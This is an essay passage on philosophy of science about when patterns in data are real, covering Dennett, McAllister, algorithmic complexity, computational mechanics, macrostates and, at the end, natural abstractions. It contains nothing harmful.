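In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a test based on compression. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the *bit map*, a complete list of the data bit by bit, whether or not anyone ever comes up with that description. He illustrated the test with six pictures of 900 dots each. A program printed each picture in ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white to make five black bars, but it got some dots wrong, more in some pictures than in others. The bit map of a picture takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can instead send the rule for the bars and the positions of the nine exceptions. Each position takes about ten bits, so the exceptions need about 90 bits and the rule adds only a few more.

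The saving shrinks as the errors increase. With a quarter of the dots wrong, a list of 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map. A better code needs only about 730 bits, because a one-in-four chance of error at each dot gives an entropy of 0.81 bits per dot. When half the dots are wrong, no code can be expected to save anything, and the bars are invisible. One of Dennett's pictures was like this. It came from the same program as the others, but he was reluctant to say that it contained a pattern nobody could discern.

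His best-known example comes from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each on or off and change in ticks. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. With two, the cell stays as it is; with three, it is on at the next tick; with any other number, it is off. A *glider* is an arrangement of five cells that reappears four ticks later in the same shape, one square further along a diagonal. Someone who knows this can immediately predict that the glider will be 100 squares further on in 400 ticks, provided it hits nothing. Getting the same answer by applying the rule to every cell of a 200 by 200 grid takes 16 million steps.

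Gliders aren't part of the rule, and no cell ever moves, but making the same predictions without gliders would take far more work. Dennett thought that beliefs are real in this way. We can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, but nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick through his eyes and nerves. A glider is also *projectable*, meaning that we can use it to predict data nobody has seen yet, and Dennett treated this as another mark of a real pattern.

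The bars are a pattern in a record, whereas the glider is a pattern in a complete, finer-level description of its world. The philosopher of physics David Wallace notes that different authors use the term "real patterns" for different relations, some between levels of description and some between the world and the phenomena. Someone watching the Game of Life can check a pattern against the complete description, but a scientist never has one.

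### Two gamblers

Dennett thought that a data set can contain more than one real pattern. He imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a long series. Jones uses a simple pattern, expects it to fail often, and looks for odds that allow for this. Brown has found regularity in what Jones calls noise, so his pattern is more complicated and fails only 5% of the time. Brown claims that his pattern is more real. Jones answers, "My pattern is perfectly real—look how rich I'm getting." He puts less effort into each bet, so he can make more of them. Dennett saw no need to say that either man was wrong. How much error to tolerate depends on how dangerous the errors are and how much effort calculation takes. Engineers make the same trade-off when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

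Brown's pattern builds on Jones's, so one could at least say that Brown knows more. In a harder case, the two men interpret the beliefs of a woman, Ella, and predict her behaviour about equally well over the long run. But they disagree about which of her actions are noise, and on one occasion about whether she will kill herself. Dennett held that there might be no deeper fact making one interpretation correct, and that the choice would then be "up to the observer".

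Dennett therefore accepts the existence claim, since it is an objective fact which descriptions are shorter than the bit map, but he rejects the privilege claim. Whether he must also reject uniqueness depends on what we try to translate. The two interpretations of Ella make different predictions, so neither translates into the other. But either interpretation, together with a full list of its exceptions, reproduces the same record of what she did, so these longer descriptions can be translated into each other.

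### Ladyman and Ross's stricter definition

James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to leave less to the observer. They are structural realists, and in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go* they use real patterns to say what exists. If nearly any regularity counted, or if the answer depended on how much noise someone would put up with, this would commit them to very little. Their definition has three requirements, which Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, explain term by term:

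- *The pattern is projectable.* One can use it to calculate things about several cases that nobody has observed. This is meant to exclude coincidences, and also "rules" that merely store one answer to one question.
- *It has a model that carries information about some pattern in the data, in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map.* Logical depth is the number of steps a computer needs to produce something from its shortest program. This excludes patterns that save nothing over a plain list. The definition mentions a model because scientists may have no direct access to the thing itself, as with the interior of the sun.
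- *No physically possible device could calculate the same data from another real pattern of lower logical depth.* This excludes redundant patterns. The restriction to possible devices means that a calculation nothing in the universe could perform doesn't make a pattern redundant.

Suñé and Martínez find that the definition still counts some redundant patterns as real. They simplify it by using the length of the shortest program in place of logical depth, and then imagine three random strings of digits, each 200 megabytes long. The data consist of two copies of the 600-megabyte block formed by joining the strings. The first string by itself is a real pattern in these data because it occurs twice. If 200 megabytes of junk are added to it, the padded string should be redundant, since the first string alone carries the same information about the data. But under the definition, a pattern is redundant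 only if one can calculate *all* the data from a simpler pattern, and nothing under 600 megabytes is enough for that. The 400-megabyte padded string therefore counts as real.

They fix this by discarding a pattern whenever a simpler one already gives all its information about the data. This rule removes the padded string and keeps the first string. They concede that someone could still make any random string into a real pattern by writing it twice and calling the result a data set.

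McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, makes the opposite complaint, that the ban on redundancy leaves at most one real pattern in any data set. This seems to be a mistake, at least on Suñé and Martínez's reading, because all three of their random strings pass. His stronger complaint is that one must already accept current physics to know which devices are physically possible, although the definition is supposed to help decide which parts of science describe reality. Ladyman and Ross openly rely on physics, but this means the data alone don't determine which patterns are real.

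### Any pattern plus a remainder

McAllister doubts that any definition of this kind can work. The argument goes back to McAllister's *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* (1997), a criticism of Bogen and Woodward, and it needs only subtraction. Choose any list of numbers as long as the data, subtract it from the data and call the difference noise. The data then equal the chosen pattern plus noise. Here are four ways to do this with the readings 2, 4, 7 and 8:

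| Pattern | Remainder | Sum of the squared remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | −3, −1, 2, 3 | 23 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | −98, −96, −93, −92 | 35,933 |
| 2, 4, 7, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Most people would say that the readings follow a rising line, with an extra 1 in third place. McAllister asks what makes this description right. It can't be that the line leaves the smallest remainder, because the full set of readings, treated as a pattern, leaves none. People could set a limit on the noise or require a certain degree of simplicity, but somebody has to choose the limit or the degree.

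In 1997 McAllister concluded that investigators decide which patterns count as phenomena. Readings of lead's melting point fit a horizontal line with a certain amount of noise, but they also fit countless other curves, on which the melting point varies. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Newton described them as slightly different curves, which fit the data with less noise and which he explained by the pull of other bodies. In McAllister's view, each man described the pattern that interested him, and neither found *the* phenomenon of planetary orbits.

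In the 2026 chapter, McAllister argues that every pattern in a data set is evidence of some structure in the world, so all patterns are real and investigators don't choose which ones are. His main example is a set of measurements of sea height around the globe. The surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the earth's rotation. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the earth's uneven mass makes its gravity uneven. It is also about 20 centimetres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, a local difference of the kind that tides, currents, winds and the temperature and saltiness of the water produce. The smaller differences have causes too, even though someone studying the effect of rotation can treat them as noise.

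This is a convincing example of several real patterns in one data set. McAllister also gives a good example of noise that proved useful. Ozone in the earth's atmosphere leaves dark lines in the spectra of stars, and astronomers studying the stars disregarded them. In 2005 R. Elizabeth Griffin used records of these spectra to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. But scientists have identified a cause in each of these cases, and a few good examples are not enough to support the claim that *all* patterns are real.

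### Prediction and compression

McAllister first responds to the two tests Dennett proposed. Suppose a fifth reading comes in at 10, which the rising line predicted and the constant 5 did not. According to McAllister, this only changes our estimate of the noise around the constant. The constant is still present in the data, with a remainder of 5 at the fifth reading. He sees no reason why a pattern should have to stay below some level of noise to be real. He adds that once every observation in science is in, what exists can't depend on which patterns people found first and which data they later checked them against.

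He is right about the order of events, but projectability doesn't have to involve it. Someone could take all the observations, fit a curve to the odd-numbered ones and see how closely it matches the even-numbered ones. A straight line might match them well, while nearly all of the infinitely many curves through the odd-numbered observations would miss them. This difference is a fact about the data, whichever half anyone saw first. It won't provide a sharp boundary between real and unreal patterns, but it gives a reason to rank the line above most of its rivals.

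The objection to compression is based on the assumption that a real cause keeps producing its own pattern while other causes change. For instance, a heater might add 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees to four successive readings while other influences add 3, 1, −1 and −2. The readings are then 5, 5, 5 and 6. The shortest description is "always 5, with an extra 1 at the end", so compression picks out the constant and misses the heater's pattern, even though the heater is still affecting the readings. McAllister concludes that compression can't be a test of whether a pattern corresponds to anything, since its result changes with the noise.

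The heater example shows that compressing a single data set can miss a real cause, but the constant may still be real. If the other influences come from a cooling system that works against the heater, something is holding the temperature near 5, and it will probably be near 5 tomorrow. If they cancelled the heater's effect by luck, a few more readings should reveal the coincidence.

### Is there a cause for 100 when 5 is 100 minus 95?

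McAllister also argues directly that every pattern has a cause. The world causes the whole of each reading, so he infers that something in the world must cause any component we choose to subtract from the reading. If nothing caused the component, he says, the size of the whole would be undetermined.

This doesn't follow. A tank that holds 5 litres of water may have received 5 litres, or it may have received 100 and lost 95. If it received only 5, the level is completely determined even though nobody poured in 100 litres or drained 95. McAllister could answer that whatever caused the 5 also caused the 100 and the −95, since 100 and −95 add up to 5. But then "every pattern has a cause" means only that the data as a whole have causes, which nobody denies.

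It is also hard to see how every pattern could be *evidence*. Any four readings contain the pattern 100, 100, 100, 100 in McAllister's sense, with some remainder, so we learn nothing about where the readings came from by finding it. Newman's objection to Russell relied on the same point, since "some relation forms a ring" was true of the four people regardless of who knew whom. The remainder that a pattern leaves does vary from one data set to the next, but McAllister doesn't let it count for or against the pattern's reality.

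His own standard for accepting structures, that we should distinguish two of them only if the data differ, also counts against him. His example is Einstein's observation in 1905 that a magnet moving past a wire produces the same current as a wire moving past a magnet, so there was no need for two separate effects. Likewise, there seems to be no need for a separate cause of the 100 if the water level would be the same without one.

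Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury both strayed from the orbits calculated from the pull of the known bodies. Urbain Le Verrier attributed Uranus's remainder, the difference between its observed and calculated motion, to an unknown planet. He worked out the planet's position, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 he suggested that another unknown planet caused Mercury's remainder, but nobody ever found one. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for Mercury's remainder with the sun and the planets already known. That remainder had a physical explanation but no separate cause, because it came from subtracting a Newtonian orbit.

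McAllister could defend a weaker claim, because his 2026 chapter doesn't settle how many structures there are. If one structure can produce many patterns, then all patterns could be real in his sense even in a world with few structures, and his conclusion is much less surprising than it sounds. He doubts this, though, and in *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010) he argued that distinct patterns are evidence for distinct structures, so that the world contains every possible structure. Mercury and the water tank are evidence against that stronger view.

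### Evidence from outside the data set

McAllister is more convincing when he says that nothing in a set of numbers marks which of its patterns are real. Woodward had compared detecting a phenomenon to adjusting a faulty radio until a favourite station comes through. McAllister answered that a listener already knows to listen for the broadcast, while an investigator with a new data set doesn't know in advance which pattern to look for.

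Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restated and defended the distinction. His basic reply is that investigators never have to work from the numbers alone, because they also have assumptions about their instruments and the sources of error. These assumptions are claims about the world that they can check. The chemist can test the thermometer in boiling water or buy purer lead. McAllister had already argued in 1997 that such assumptions only explain how people come to *believe* that a pattern is a phenomenon. If they learned the assumptions from earlier data, he said, they faced the same problem with that data.

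That would be a serious regress if investigators could only look at data, but they can also intervene. If they repeatedly raise the pressure on the lead and the melting point rises each time, they have good reason to think that the dependence on pressure is a property of the lead and not a product of their choice of curve. As McAllister remarks, one scientist may study the near-constancy of lead's melting point while another studies how it varies with pressure, but the two findings are compatible. The scientists' interests determine which question each of them asks, which is no reason to think that those interests also determine the answers.

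In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman puts more weight on independent kinds of measurement. He thinks the Game of Life is a misleading model of science, partly because a glider shows up in only one kind of data, the states of the cells, whereas real objects show up in several. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin collected estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, from quite different physical processes. Their agreement persuaded doubters such as Henri Poincaré that atoms exist. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain rocks and fossils, and came to accept them after studying magnetism on the ocean floor.

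Independent measurements also distinguish the real patterns in the sea from arbitrary ones. Astronomers can measure the earth's rotation by watching the stars, and satellite orbits reveal its uneven gravity, without anyone measuring the height of the water. An electricity meter would detect the heater even when the cooling system cancelled its effect on the thermometer. But if the tank only ever received 5 litres, no meter on its pipes would register 100 litres.

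McAllister has criticised this criterion elsewhere, and his argument seems to apply here too, since two data sets combined are one larger data set, which also contains every pattern. Still, a value of Avogadro's number that leaves small remainders in several unrelated experiments is unusual, and a value picked at random would not do so. Nobody can say exactly how close the agreement has to be, so some cases are unclear, but it hardly follows that every value is equally well supported.

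Ladyman's position supports a limited form of the privilege claim. He holds that what exists depends on the scale and the kind of situation, and he denies that we should assume there is a most fundamental level. James Clerk Maxwell wrote that a body counts as a particle when the distances between its parts don't matter for the investigation, so even a planet may be one. Ladyman comments that, although Maxwell mentions purposes, the world limits which descriptions work. No purpose would make classical mechanics a good account of how electrons behave. Similarly, the number of tectonic plates depends on how one defines a plate, but everybody agrees about the major ones.

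### How much interpretation a pattern needs

Tyler Millhouse's 2021 paper "Really Real Patterns" focuses on how an observer interprets the data, rather than on the data themselves. According to a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, his criterion is that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be. One of his examples is a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner and showed photographs of people. An analysis that didn't correct for the thousands of comparisons involved found apparent activity in its brain.

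Millhouse measures the complexity of an interpretation by the length of the computer program that would carry it out. A program could match the falling temperatures of a cup of tea to the moves of a chess game, but it would have to contain the game, because the temperatures provide almost no information about the moves. Dennett described a chess-playing computer that could in principle be built from gliders in the Game of Life. A program to translate that computer's states into moves would be long by ordinary standards, but the same program would work for game after game, because the computer itself would be producing the moves.

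Millhouse requires an interpretation to be faithful to the system as well as short, because a program that answers "100" to every reading is very short and would find the constant 100 anywhere. With both requirements, his criterion explains what is wrong with arbitrary patterns better than a limit on noise does, and it allows patterns to be more or less real regardless of anyone's interests. But it depends on how program length is measured, and an interpretation that takes a short program in one programming language may take a longer one in another.

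## Can a system's best description be defined without an observer?

Two mathematical theories are attempts to define the best description of data without an observer. The first defines it as the shortest program that prints the data. A program's length depends on the programming language, so the choice of language has to be dealt with before the observer can be left out. The second theory defines the best description as the smallest memory that allows the best possible prediction. The two theories can be compared using a simple source of 0s and 1s. After a 1, the source always emits a 0. After a 0, it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. In the long run, a third of its symbols are 1s.

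### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. A string of 10,000 1s has very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. The first 10,000 digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Grünwald and Vitányi show by counting in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008) that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

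Strings from our source fall in between. A symbol that follows a 0 takes one bit to specify, because a coin toss decides it, and a symbol that follows a 1 takes none, because it has to be a 0. Two thirds of the symbols follow a 0, so the shortest program for a typical string of 3,000 symbols has about 2,000 bits.

These figures depend on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. Suppose that the shortest Java program for a string has 2,000 bits. Someone who works in Lisp can write a compiler, which is a Lisp program that translates Java programs, and feed it the Java program. The string's complexity in Lisp is therefore at most 2,000 bits plus the length of the compiler. The argument also works in the other direction, so for any two general-purpose languages

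|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *C*

where *C* depends on the two languages but not on the string *x*.

A 100,000-bit compiler hardly matters for a string of a billion symbols, but for our 3,000 symbols it is fifty times as long as the program it translates. Every collected data set is one particular string, and Grünwald and Vitányi accept that a complexity figure for one particular string doesn't mean much and that the theory is really about what happens as strings get longer.

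With enough data, the choice of language stops mattering between models that predict differently, but it always matters between equivalent models. For the mass on a spring, the model with position and velocity saves exactly as many bits on a record of any length as the model with their difference and sum. Only the lengths of the models themselves differ, and a language with built-in symbols for the difference and the sum could reverse which one is shorter.

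Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every string. We can keep finding shorter programs for a string, but in general we can't tell when we have reached the shortest. That alone doesn't make the complexity depend on an observer, since a quantity can have a definite value that nobody can calculate. But in practice people estimate it with compression software such as gzip, which finds only the kinds of regularity its designers provided for. For example, gzip would find almost no regularity in the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them.

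### A model and a remainder

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for coin tosses, so it can't by itself measure structure. Of the 2,000 bits that describe a string from our source, nearly all record the tosses and only a few express the rule. In the 1970s Kolmogorov suggested separating the two with a *two-part code*. The first part describes a model, which here is a set of strings that share some property. The second part, the remainder, picks out one string from the set, which takes log₂ *N* bits if the set has *N* members. Suppose that our 3,000 symbols happen to include exactly 1,000 1s. Here are four models of them:

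| Model: all strings that | Length of model | Length of remainder |
|---|---|---|
| have 3,000 symbols | short | 3,000 bits |
| have 3,000 symbols and no two 1s in a row | short | 2,083 bits |
| have 3,000 symbols, no two 1s in a row and exactly 1,000 1s | short | 1,995 bits |
| are identical to this one | about 2,000 bits | none |

"Short" means a few dozen bits in a suitable language. The last two models give about the same total, and no description of the string is much shorter. Grünwald and Vitányi call the shortest program for a set that reaches this minimum an *algorithmic sufficient statistic*. It is *minimal* if no simpler set also reaches the minimum, so the third model is better than the fourth. They use a picture of rain to show what a good model leaves out. The sender can transmit that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random.

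This partly answers McAllister's pattern-plus-noise argument, because here even a pattern that leaves no remainder has to pay for its own description.

The definition seems to involve no observer apart from the constant *C*, but it allows too many sets of strings, because it accepts any set that a program can generate. We could run all programs of up to 2,000 bits side by side and list the strings they print. Unless our string is among the very last to appear, it belongs to a large stretch of this list that a very short program can generate. Stating its place in that stretch takes slightly under 2,000 bits. The stretch therefore does about as well as the third model in the table, yet it leaves out the rule about 1s, and we learn from it only that some program of 2,000 bits prints our string.

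In *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, Epstein (2024) argues that practically every string in the physical world has a model like this, however intricate its structure. The argument relies on a postulate by Leonid Levin, which implies that nothing in nature carries much information about which programs eventually stop. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi had shown in *Algorithmic Statistics* that some strings have no adequate model simpler than the string itself, but such strings are rare. Epstein compares the unrestricted theory to a hypothesis that no observation could contradict, and concludes that separating a model from noise requires substantial limits on which models to consider and how to encode them. The observer therefore still has to choose these limits, which is a bigger choice than choosing a programming language.

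### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd faced the same difficulty. They wanted a measure closer to what people ordinarily mean by complexity, which a long run of coin tosses doesn't have. In *Effective Complexity* (2004), they defined the effective complexity of a thing as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities".

In *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2011) use a precise version of this definition. A model is a probability distribution that has the string as a typical outcome. Its *total information*, which is its entropy plus the length of the shortest program that computes it, may exceed the string's Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a set tolerance. The string's effective complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes a distribution meeting these conditions. They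 proved that if the tolerance grows in proportion to the string's length, long strings from any source with unchanging statistics almost always have an effective complexity hardly greater than the number of bits needed to write down their length.

Gell-Mann and Lloyd had expected something like this. They warned that without other conditions "every entity would come out simple", and proposed adding some. Ay and colleagues point out that these conditions are subjective, because they express what the observer already knows.

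In *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2003), McAllister objected that the effective complexity of an empirical data set depends on what investigators want to know. For instance, someone studying the earth's rotation would count fewer of the differences in the sea heights as regular than someone studying its gravity. For a string of digits with no physical meaning, he thought the effective complexity was close to zero, equal to the string's whole Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the criterion for regularity.

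The mathematics largely supports him. The simplest adequate model of a string nearly always has a complexity close to zero, and the model that contains only the string itself has the string's full complexity. Somebody has to restrict the set of models to get a value in between.

Defenders of effective complexity have replied that a context can fix its value, at least in principle. They include in the context a theory that determines which other things are similar to the one under study and which of their shared features are regular. The value therefore reflects the investigation as well as the thing. This seems a reasonable defence of effective complexity as a tool, but those who make it accept McAllister's main point, since investigators with another theory would get another value. There also doesn't seem to be a rule for converting one value into another, as there is for times and distances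 in relativity.

### Doing without a true model

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen made the choice of models an explicit part of the method. His *minimum description length* principle dates from 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises it as the idea that the best explanation of some data is their shortest description. In practice, an investigator chooses a limited class of models and a way to encode them, and then looks for the model *M* that minimises

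*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

which is the length of the model plus the length of the data *D* when encoded with its help.

For our 3,000 symbols, the investigator might consider models in which the probability of a 1 depends on the previous *k* symbols. With *k* = 0, the model is a coin that gives a 1 a third of the time, and the data take about 2,755 bits. With *k* = 1 or *k* = 2, the data take 2,000 bits, but the *k* = 2 model has more probabilities to specify, so *k* = 1 gives the shortest total description. An investigator whose model class contained only coins would have chosen the biased coin and had no reason within the method to suspect a problem.

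Rissanen did not see this as a defect, because he did not assume that the class contained a true model, or even that there was one. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) describes the philosophy behind the principle as a search for efficient descriptions, not for the distribution that generated the data. The principle can therefore be used on data like the credit records, for which Höltgen and Williamson doubt that a true distribution exists. But someone who adopts Rissanen's view can't treat a description's shortness as evidence that the description is the system's own.

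*Local Compositional Complexity* uses description length more ambitiously, to decide which large-scale quantities belong to a physical system. Under this proposal, temperature is an inherent feature of a gas if stating it shortens the description of the molecules by more than the length of the statement. The paper compares a quantity that fails this test to white stripes on a white horse. Saying that the horse has them would not exactly be false, but it would complicate the description for no benefit.

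This is a better criterion than asking what interests an experimenter, and it also determines how precisely to state the temperature. But it only selects from a list of candidate quantities, which someone has to draw up. The paper suggests using all conserved quantities, such as energy. That list at least comes from physics, though the length of the description would still depend on how one encoded the molecules.

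### The smallest perfect memory

*Computational mechanics*, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, does not measure programs at all. It asks what someone would have to remember about a process's past in order to predict its future as well as possible. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probability to every possible future:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2)

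For our source, only the latest symbol matters. All pasts that end in 0 form one causal state, and all pasts that end in 1 form the other. The source spends two thirds of its time in the first state and one third in the second. The entropy of the causal states is the process's *statistical complexity*, which here is

(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits

This is how much information about the past the best predictor has to store on average.

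Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that causal states predict the future as well as the entire past does. They also proved that no other set of states that predicts equally well has a lower entropy, and that any set with equal predictive power and the same entropy is the same set under different names, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability.

The two-state source illustrates the proof. If we merge the two states, we have to give a 1 the same one-in-three chance every time, which raises the uncertainty about each symbol from 0.667 bits to 0.918. If we instead split the first state according to whether the last two symbols were 00 or 10, we have three equally likely states and must store 1.585 bits, but our predictions are no better. In general, mixing pasts from different causal states makes predictions worse, so every perfect predictor must use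 either the causal states or a finer division of them.

With this result, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove the uniqueness claim for one kind of model. They avoid the trade-off that left Gaines without a single best probabilistic model, because they compare size only among sets of states that predict as well as possible. They also measure size by entropy, so the result does not depend on a programming language.

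Shalizi and Crutchfield wrote that the ultimate goal was to "let the process describe itself, on its own terms". Their theorems assume that we know the exact probability of every sequence, that time comes in steps, that the statistics never change, and that we predict only from the process's own past. They expected that mathematicians could relax several of these assumptions. But the theorems also assume a list of possible symbols, so the process depends on what someone or something records.

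Causal states are also "causal" only in the very weak sense that Shalizi and Crutchfield use, in which one kind of event regularly leads to another. A barometer's past readings help to predict a storm, so they would help determine the causal states of a record of barometer readings and weather, even though moving the needle by hand would not change the weather.

Physicists still use the theory. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) uses it to define patterns in rows of tiny interacting magnets, and other researchers have found causal states inside neural networks.

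### A coarser instrument needs more memory

Now suppose an instrument reads our source two symbols at a time and reports only whether each pair contains a 1. It reads the first and second symbols, then the third and fourth, and so on. The source is the same as before, and the instrument never makes a mistake.

A "no" means that the pair was 00, so the latest symbol is certainly a 0. The next pair will be 00 with probability 1/4, 01 with probability 1/4 or 10 with probability 1/2. If the next report is "yes", it rules out 00, and the chance that the latest symbol is a 1 is now 1/3. This matters for prediction. If the latest symbol is a 0, the chance that the next report is "no" is 1/4. If the latest symbol is a 1, the symbol after it has to be a 0, and the chance of a "no" rises to 1/2. Each further "yes" makes it more likely that the latest symbol is a 1:

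| "Yes" reports since the last "no" | Chance that the latest symbol is a 1 | Chance that the next report is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| 10 | 5/6 | 11/24 |

After *n* "yes" reports, the chance that the latest symbol is a 1 is *n*/(*n* + 2), and the chance that the next report is "no" is

1/2 − 1/(2(*n* + 2))

This differs for every *n*, so no two run lengths belong to the same causal state, and the reports have infinitely many causal states. Their statistical complexity is about 2.53 bits, compared with 0.918 bits for the symbols. A perfect predictor therefore has to remember more to predict the reports than to predict the symbols, even though the reports provide less information about the source. Infinite sets of causal states are not unusual in the theory. According to *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), the set may be finite,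 fractal or continuous, depending on the process.

How the instrument moves along the sequence also matters. If it moved one symbol at a time, so that its pairs overlapped, each 1 would produce exactly two "yes" reports. An observer would then need to remember only whether the number of "yes" reports since the last "no" was even or odd. The reports would have two causal states, matching the two states of the source.

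With the separate pairs, the source of the reports is still a machine with two states. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* warns against confusing such hidden states with the states of a predictor. The source's states determine what will happen, but someone who sees only the reports usually can't tell which state it is in. The infinitely many causal states represent different degrees of confidence about that. They are objective in the sense that anyone who knew the probabilities and had the same reports should be equally confident. But the best predictor is not the same as the smallest mechanism that could have produced the data, so causal states don't always reveal how the source works.

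The theorem singles out the model with infinitely many states only if the observer also insists on the best possible prediction. Someone who remembers nothing and always gives "no" a one-in-three chance has an average uncertainty of 0.918 bits per report. The perfect predictor reduces this to about 0.904. Dennett's Jones, who tolerated errors to save effort, would surely forget the past here and use a single state. A more careful gambler might distinguish the first few run lengths and treat the rest alike.

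### Macrostates

Physicists face the same question when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure. A *microstate* specifies every molecule's position and velocity, and a *macrostate* is the set of all microstates that share certain large-scale properties. Some physicists, including E. T. Jaynes, held that the entropy of a gas measures only our ignorance of its microstate. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, object that on this view "an ice-cube melts when I become sufficiently ignorant of it". A purely physical account also has a problem, because it seems to require a single correct level of description, yet physicists successfully describe the same fluid by its overall temperature and pressure, by the density at each place, or by its individual molecules.

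Shalizi and Moore propose that macrostates are partly subjective, because observers choose where to begin, and partly objective, because the system's dynamics determine where they end up. Observers begin with the quantities they can measure and want to predict. If past measurements improve the predictions, the current values don't capture everything relevant, and the observers need to make finer distinctions. They can drop distinctions that make no difference to the future. The process ends with the causal states of the original measurements.

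A magnet illustrates the first kind of correction. A piece of iron's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to earlier, so the current field is not enough to predict the response. Physicists can either track the iron's whole history or measure its magnetisation, which makes the history unnecessary. Liquid crystals illustrate the second. In some of them, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction, but each rod is the same when turned end to end. An observer who recorded the direction as an arrow would find that the arrowhead pointed one way or the other by chance, and that ignoring it did not affect the predictions.

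Often several variables are equally good to add. If we already measure the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, we get the same macrostates whether we add its temperature or the number of molecules. Similarly, the position of the mass on the spring does not show which way it is moving, but two successive readings of the ruler usually do, so the ruler's causal states correspond to combinations of position and velocity. They correspond equally well to the spring's other pairs of variables, such as energy and phase, because each pair distinguishes the same states of motion. Computational mechanics therefore defines a unique set of causal states, but it does not favor any one of the intertranslatable sets of variables that describe them.

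A different instrument may lead to a different level of description. Shalizi and Moore accept this, and say that each of our questions has a definite answer but that "Nature has no preferred questions". But the questions don't have to come from a person. A piston responds to a gas's pressure and not to the position of any particular molecule, whether or not anyone is watching. In that case the physical connection between the gas and the piston determines what counts as an observation.

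They also remark that the causal states of a coarser measurement can't be finer than the states of a detailed measurement that is already causal. This doesn't seem right for the pair reports, which have infinitely many causal states even though their source has only two. So knowing a system's most detailed causal states doesn't guarantee that every coarser description will be simpler.

Shalizi and Moore suggest one way to compare levels that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know. They define *predictive efficiency* as the share of the stored information that helps predict the future. The internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure fluctuates slightly, and its exact value carries about 33.3 bits of information. Of these, 28.9 bits are useful for predicting the energy a millisecond later, so the efficiency is 87%. The microstate contains about 6.6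 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them are useful for predicting the microstate even a nanosecond later. Shalizi and Moore call the coarser description *emergent* when it has the higher efficiency, as it does here.

The argon's energy has the higher efficiency whether we predict a nanosecond or a millisecond ahead, so the result doesn't depend on a convenient choice of time scale. But efficiency alone can't pick out the right level. Among sealed boxes with different numbers of molecules, each box's number never changes, so its present value predicts its future value with 100% efficiency. It gives no information about the fluctuations in energy, though, so we have to care about those fluctuations to prefer the energy to the number of molecules.

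Shalizi and Moore also admit that they can't explain why some variables are so widely useful. Temperature is a good variable for almost everything, and it plays similar roles in systems with very different microscopic physics. The direction of the molecules, by contrast, matters in a liquid crystal but is no use in many other materials. If the choice of variables depended only on what somebody wanted to know, temperature's wide usefulness would be a surprising coincidence. One possible explanation is that people asking many different questions would end up needing the same variables, which is the idea behind later work on natural latents.

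## When must two observers arrive at the same concepts?

People with very different purposes keep finding temperature useful, and John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI safety, thinks that most everyday concepts are like this. A gear contains an enormous number of jiggling atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided his proposal into three parts:

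- *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a summary far shorter than the full description contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world.
- *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence.* A wide variety of minds and machines learn to use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth expects short summaries to exist because noise and chaos destroy most details before they can affect anything far away. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but the movements of the cat's individual hairs never affect the mouse in any way it could predict. Most other animals near the cat could ignore the hairs too.

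Wentworth regarded the first two parts as claims to test by experiment. He hoped to prove theorems about the third, partly because it would mean that people could recognise their own concepts inside an AI.

### Mediation and redundancy

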